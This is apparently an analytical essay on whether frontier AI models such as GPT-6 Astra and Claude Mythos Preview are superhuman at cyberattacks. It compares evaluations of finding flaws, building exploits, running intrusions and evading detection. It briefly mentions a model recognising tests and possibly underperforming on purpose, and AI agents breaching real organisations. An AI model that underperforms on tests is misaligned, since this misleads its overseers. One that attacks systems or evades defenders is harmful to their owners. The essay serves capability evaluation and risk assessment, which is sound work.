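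During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. This is impressive because the benchmark supplies known flaws and doesn't require finding new ones. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because when a model succeeds through a different flaw, we can't tell whether it could have exploited the one it was given.

Experts then led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. Its exploit chain for the browser escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into an administrator's. Against Calder Pumps, the first chain could get an attacker onto an engineer's laptop, and the second could give the attacker full control of a similar machine.

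Elite human teams have done both, as in Operation Triangulation, whose victims didn't even have to open anything. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts Astra needed, how long they took or how much the experts helped. The experts' help matters because both conditions for a Critical rating cover what a model can do largely on its own.

### Irregular's tests of the same model

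Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on three sets of tasks. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each gives the model an objective that testers can check, and nobody plants a flaw or a route for it to find. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

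| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (whole operations) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

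Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular assigned these difficulty levels based on its own expectations, which evidently didn't match how difficult the challenges were for these models.

Both models failed every Elite challenge, but there were at most 31 of these if the reported percentages are shares of challenges solved. Sol solved 34 challenges, all below Elite, and its success rate was no more than about 17% at any level, so at least 195 of the 226 challenges must be below Elite. Failing all 31 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9%, and if there were only ten, the rate could be as high as 26%. An attacker who could break into even 9% of the hardest targets would be formidable, so these results don't rule out a dangerous level of skill.

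Along the way, Astra found several zero-days in real products. One was in a widely used open-source database, and Astra's exploit for it could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was on an up-to-date mobile device, where an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages, making plans and recovering from failures. Astra scored 59%, a large lead over other AI systems, and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that scores from different companies are comparable.

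Astra improved on two of the three kinds of short task, but its evasion score barely changed. It solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short tasks at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two areas, the two it never solved must both have been evasion tasks.

Calder pays a firm to watch its logs. If Astra completed 59% of its operations against targets like this and went unnoticed in 52%, it would complete about 31% unnoticed, assuming success and evasion are independent. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from tests with different tasks. If evasion did not improve, even a model that completed every operation would go unnoticed in only 52% of them.

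### Where the two accounts conflict

Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." OpenAI concluded that Astra can develop exploits for many well-protected systems. Both conclusions could be true, partly because neither organisation specifies what counts as hardened. OpenAI's successes also relied on conditions that a "fully hardened" target might not offer. The browser attack needed someone to open a file, and the operating-system attack needed an account on the machine.

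The two kinds of test also measure different things. Experts testing a model's limits can choose promising targets and keep trying, and a single working chain shows that the model can build one. A benchmark measures how often the model succeeds on targets that others chose. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts could impress the experts and still score close to zero on the benchmark.

OpenAI's and Irregular's findings conflict on how far Astra's successes generalise. Irregular's testers had switched off the sandbox when Astra exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, and they noted that a complete attack would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra did escape a browser's sandbox. If OpenAI's browser was fully hardened in Irregular's sense, Irregular's tests understate what Astra can do. If it wasn't, OpenAI's published examples are weak evidence about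 fully hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system are weak support for a claim about "many" systems.

Irregular's result matters more than OpenAI's stronger claim for deciding whether Astra is superhuman, though OpenAI's claim is good enough for choosing safeguards. People have broken into very hardened targets, including the up-to-date iPhones that NSO's customers attacked with FORCEDENTRY. If a target like that counts as fully hardened, Irregular did not see Astra do anything that matches the best human teams.

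### AISI's undefended networks

AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls *cyber ranges*, test whole operations. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

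AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gain at least this large nearly one time in five, so this result by itself is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, and the earlier version had got stuck in its ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

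Neither range had active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The ranges are also poor tests of superhuman skill, because AISI expects people to finish The Last Ones in 20 hours. Finishing sooner would show only that a model is faster than people, and Mythos Preview failed in 4 of its 10 attempts.

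### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a better test because nobody deliberately built an attack route into it. Help Net Security describes three separate zones, for office work, network management and research. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The models began without login credentials for the network and had to gain administrative control of the research zone with no instructions on how to do it.

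GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

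Both models succeeded every time on the range, and the newer one was about 2.8 times as fast, but this doesn't show whether it can break into anything the older one can't. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's own tests as showing a moderate gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Irregular's as showing none. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. A model that holds back during tests would score below its true ability, though nobody has shown that this happened in the cyber tests.

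No human team attacked Zero Energy, but the cost allows a rough comparison. At RAND's rate of $100,000 per person-year, skilled work costs about $50 an hour, so $168 would buy less than three and a half hours. Any human team would be very unlikely to break into an unfamiliar, hardened network for so little, given that the people who reviewed its design hadn't found a complete route. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore almost certainly much cheaper than a human team on this network. A claim of qualitative superiority depends on whether a good team would succeed in three months, which is unknown.

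The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. Mathur reports that, because of the router error, the models started from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise", so the test left out much of the work of getting in from outside. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards, and no people were monitoring the network.

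AISI says the results should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is a reasonable description of the models' skill under these conditions, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. But it is misleading as a prediction of how the models would do against a real hardened company, where starting from outside the network and facing current patches and an alert security team would make the attack harder.

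Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he also said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

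AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. It called this original research and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. Good human security researchers work this way all the time, so the behaviour suggests that the models have picked up an important part of the human method. A test with human teams would be needed to show whether they use it better.

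TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes how AI agents also breached real organisations in 2026, so their abilities aren't confined to simulations. People regularly breach real organisations too, so these incidents don't by themselves show superhuman performance.

### Claude Mythos Preview and real software

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview separates building exploits from finding flaws. To measure exploit building, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because early tests used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview.

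This is good evidence of a jump among AI systems, but the index doesn't show where people would score. A model seven months ahead of the AI trend could be behind the best exploit writers or far ahead of them.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark Epoch knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch instead counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the programme that gave companies access to Mythos Preview also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget, and even small models recognised some of Anthropic's examples when shown the right code.

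Several companies in the programme compared the model with people. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that models of this kind had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times as fast in calendar time, but the figure doesn't show how many copies ran at once or whether testers with a full year would have found the same flaws. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare said that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into serious exploits. That is a promising sign of skill, because people who look at such bugs separately can easily miss the danger.

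The most useful comparison is still by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which rated the model equal to elite security researchers but no better, and saw no new class of flaw in what the model found. Mozilla judged the model's work without running a contest between the model and the researchers, so the comparison can't show whether they would have found the same flaws in the same time.

Mythos Preview's results were much less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch, curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was any more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

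Mythos Preview may be no better than those tools at finding flaws, or it may be much better but the earlier tools had left very little to find. Running both the earlier tools and Mythos Preview on a copy of curl from before the AI scans could help settle this, though Mythos Preview's training data might include the fixes published since then.

The curl result is weak evidence about speed, because even a fast searcher finds little in code that others have already searched. It is stronger evidence about qualitative superiority, because a system that could find kinds of flaws that people and older tools miss should do best in such code. But one program can't settle the matter, since curl may contain no flaws of a new kind. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which people had also checked heavily, so its record on such code is mixed.

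### Which kind of lead do they have?

The table gives a judgement for each ability, based on the strongest systems tested. "No sign" means the tests could have shown some evidence of qualitative superiority but didn't, and "untested" means the tests couldn't have shown any.

| Ability | Human baseline | Faster? | Better informed? | Qualitatively superior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Companies' judgements, but no contest | Very likely | Likely | No sign |
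| Building exploits | None on the same tasks | Likely | Unknown | No sign |
| Running operations | An estimate for The Last Ones, none for Zero Energy | Very likely, if nobody is watching | Likely | Untested |
| Avoiding detection | None | Unknown | Unknown | No sign |

**Finding flaws** is the ability for which the evidence that models are faster than people is strongest. The models can read far more code than people can, and many copies can search different files at once. They probably also benefit from having information about more kinds of software than any one person does, but nobody has measured how much this matters by comparing them with people given the same information. Mozilla, whose engineers know the browser's code very well, saw no new class of flaw, which is the strongest evidence against a difference in quality.

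For **building exploits**, the closest human figure is the median of 22 days in RAND's study of zero-days. That study covered different and much older flaws, so the figure can't show how far ahead Astra is. A perfect score on ExploitBench can't show it either, because the human experts who first exploited such flaws might also score close to 100% with enough time. Success on flaws that several strong teams had failed to exploit would be better evidence. Astra's failure on Irregular's hardest targets suggests that in September 2026 it still couldn't build some exploits that people can.

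In **running operations**, the systems might already be ahead of people in more than speed, but nobody has checked. In Zero Energy, the Astra models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, a combination that few individuals have. AISI cut the models off from the internet, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training and what they could discover on the network. A fair human opponent would therefore be a team of specialists with manuals, a search tool and months to work. If several such teams failed, that would be much stronger evidence of qualitative superiority than anything published so far.

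People are probably still better than AI systems at **avoiding detection**. The intruders that RAND describes stay hidden for years, while Astra failed about half the time on Irregular's short evasion tasks. The comparison is loose, because we don't know how elite attackers would score on those tasks or how Astra would do in a year-long operation. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. That will show whether the models can get in by themselves, but measuring how well they hide would also require a security team trying to catch them.
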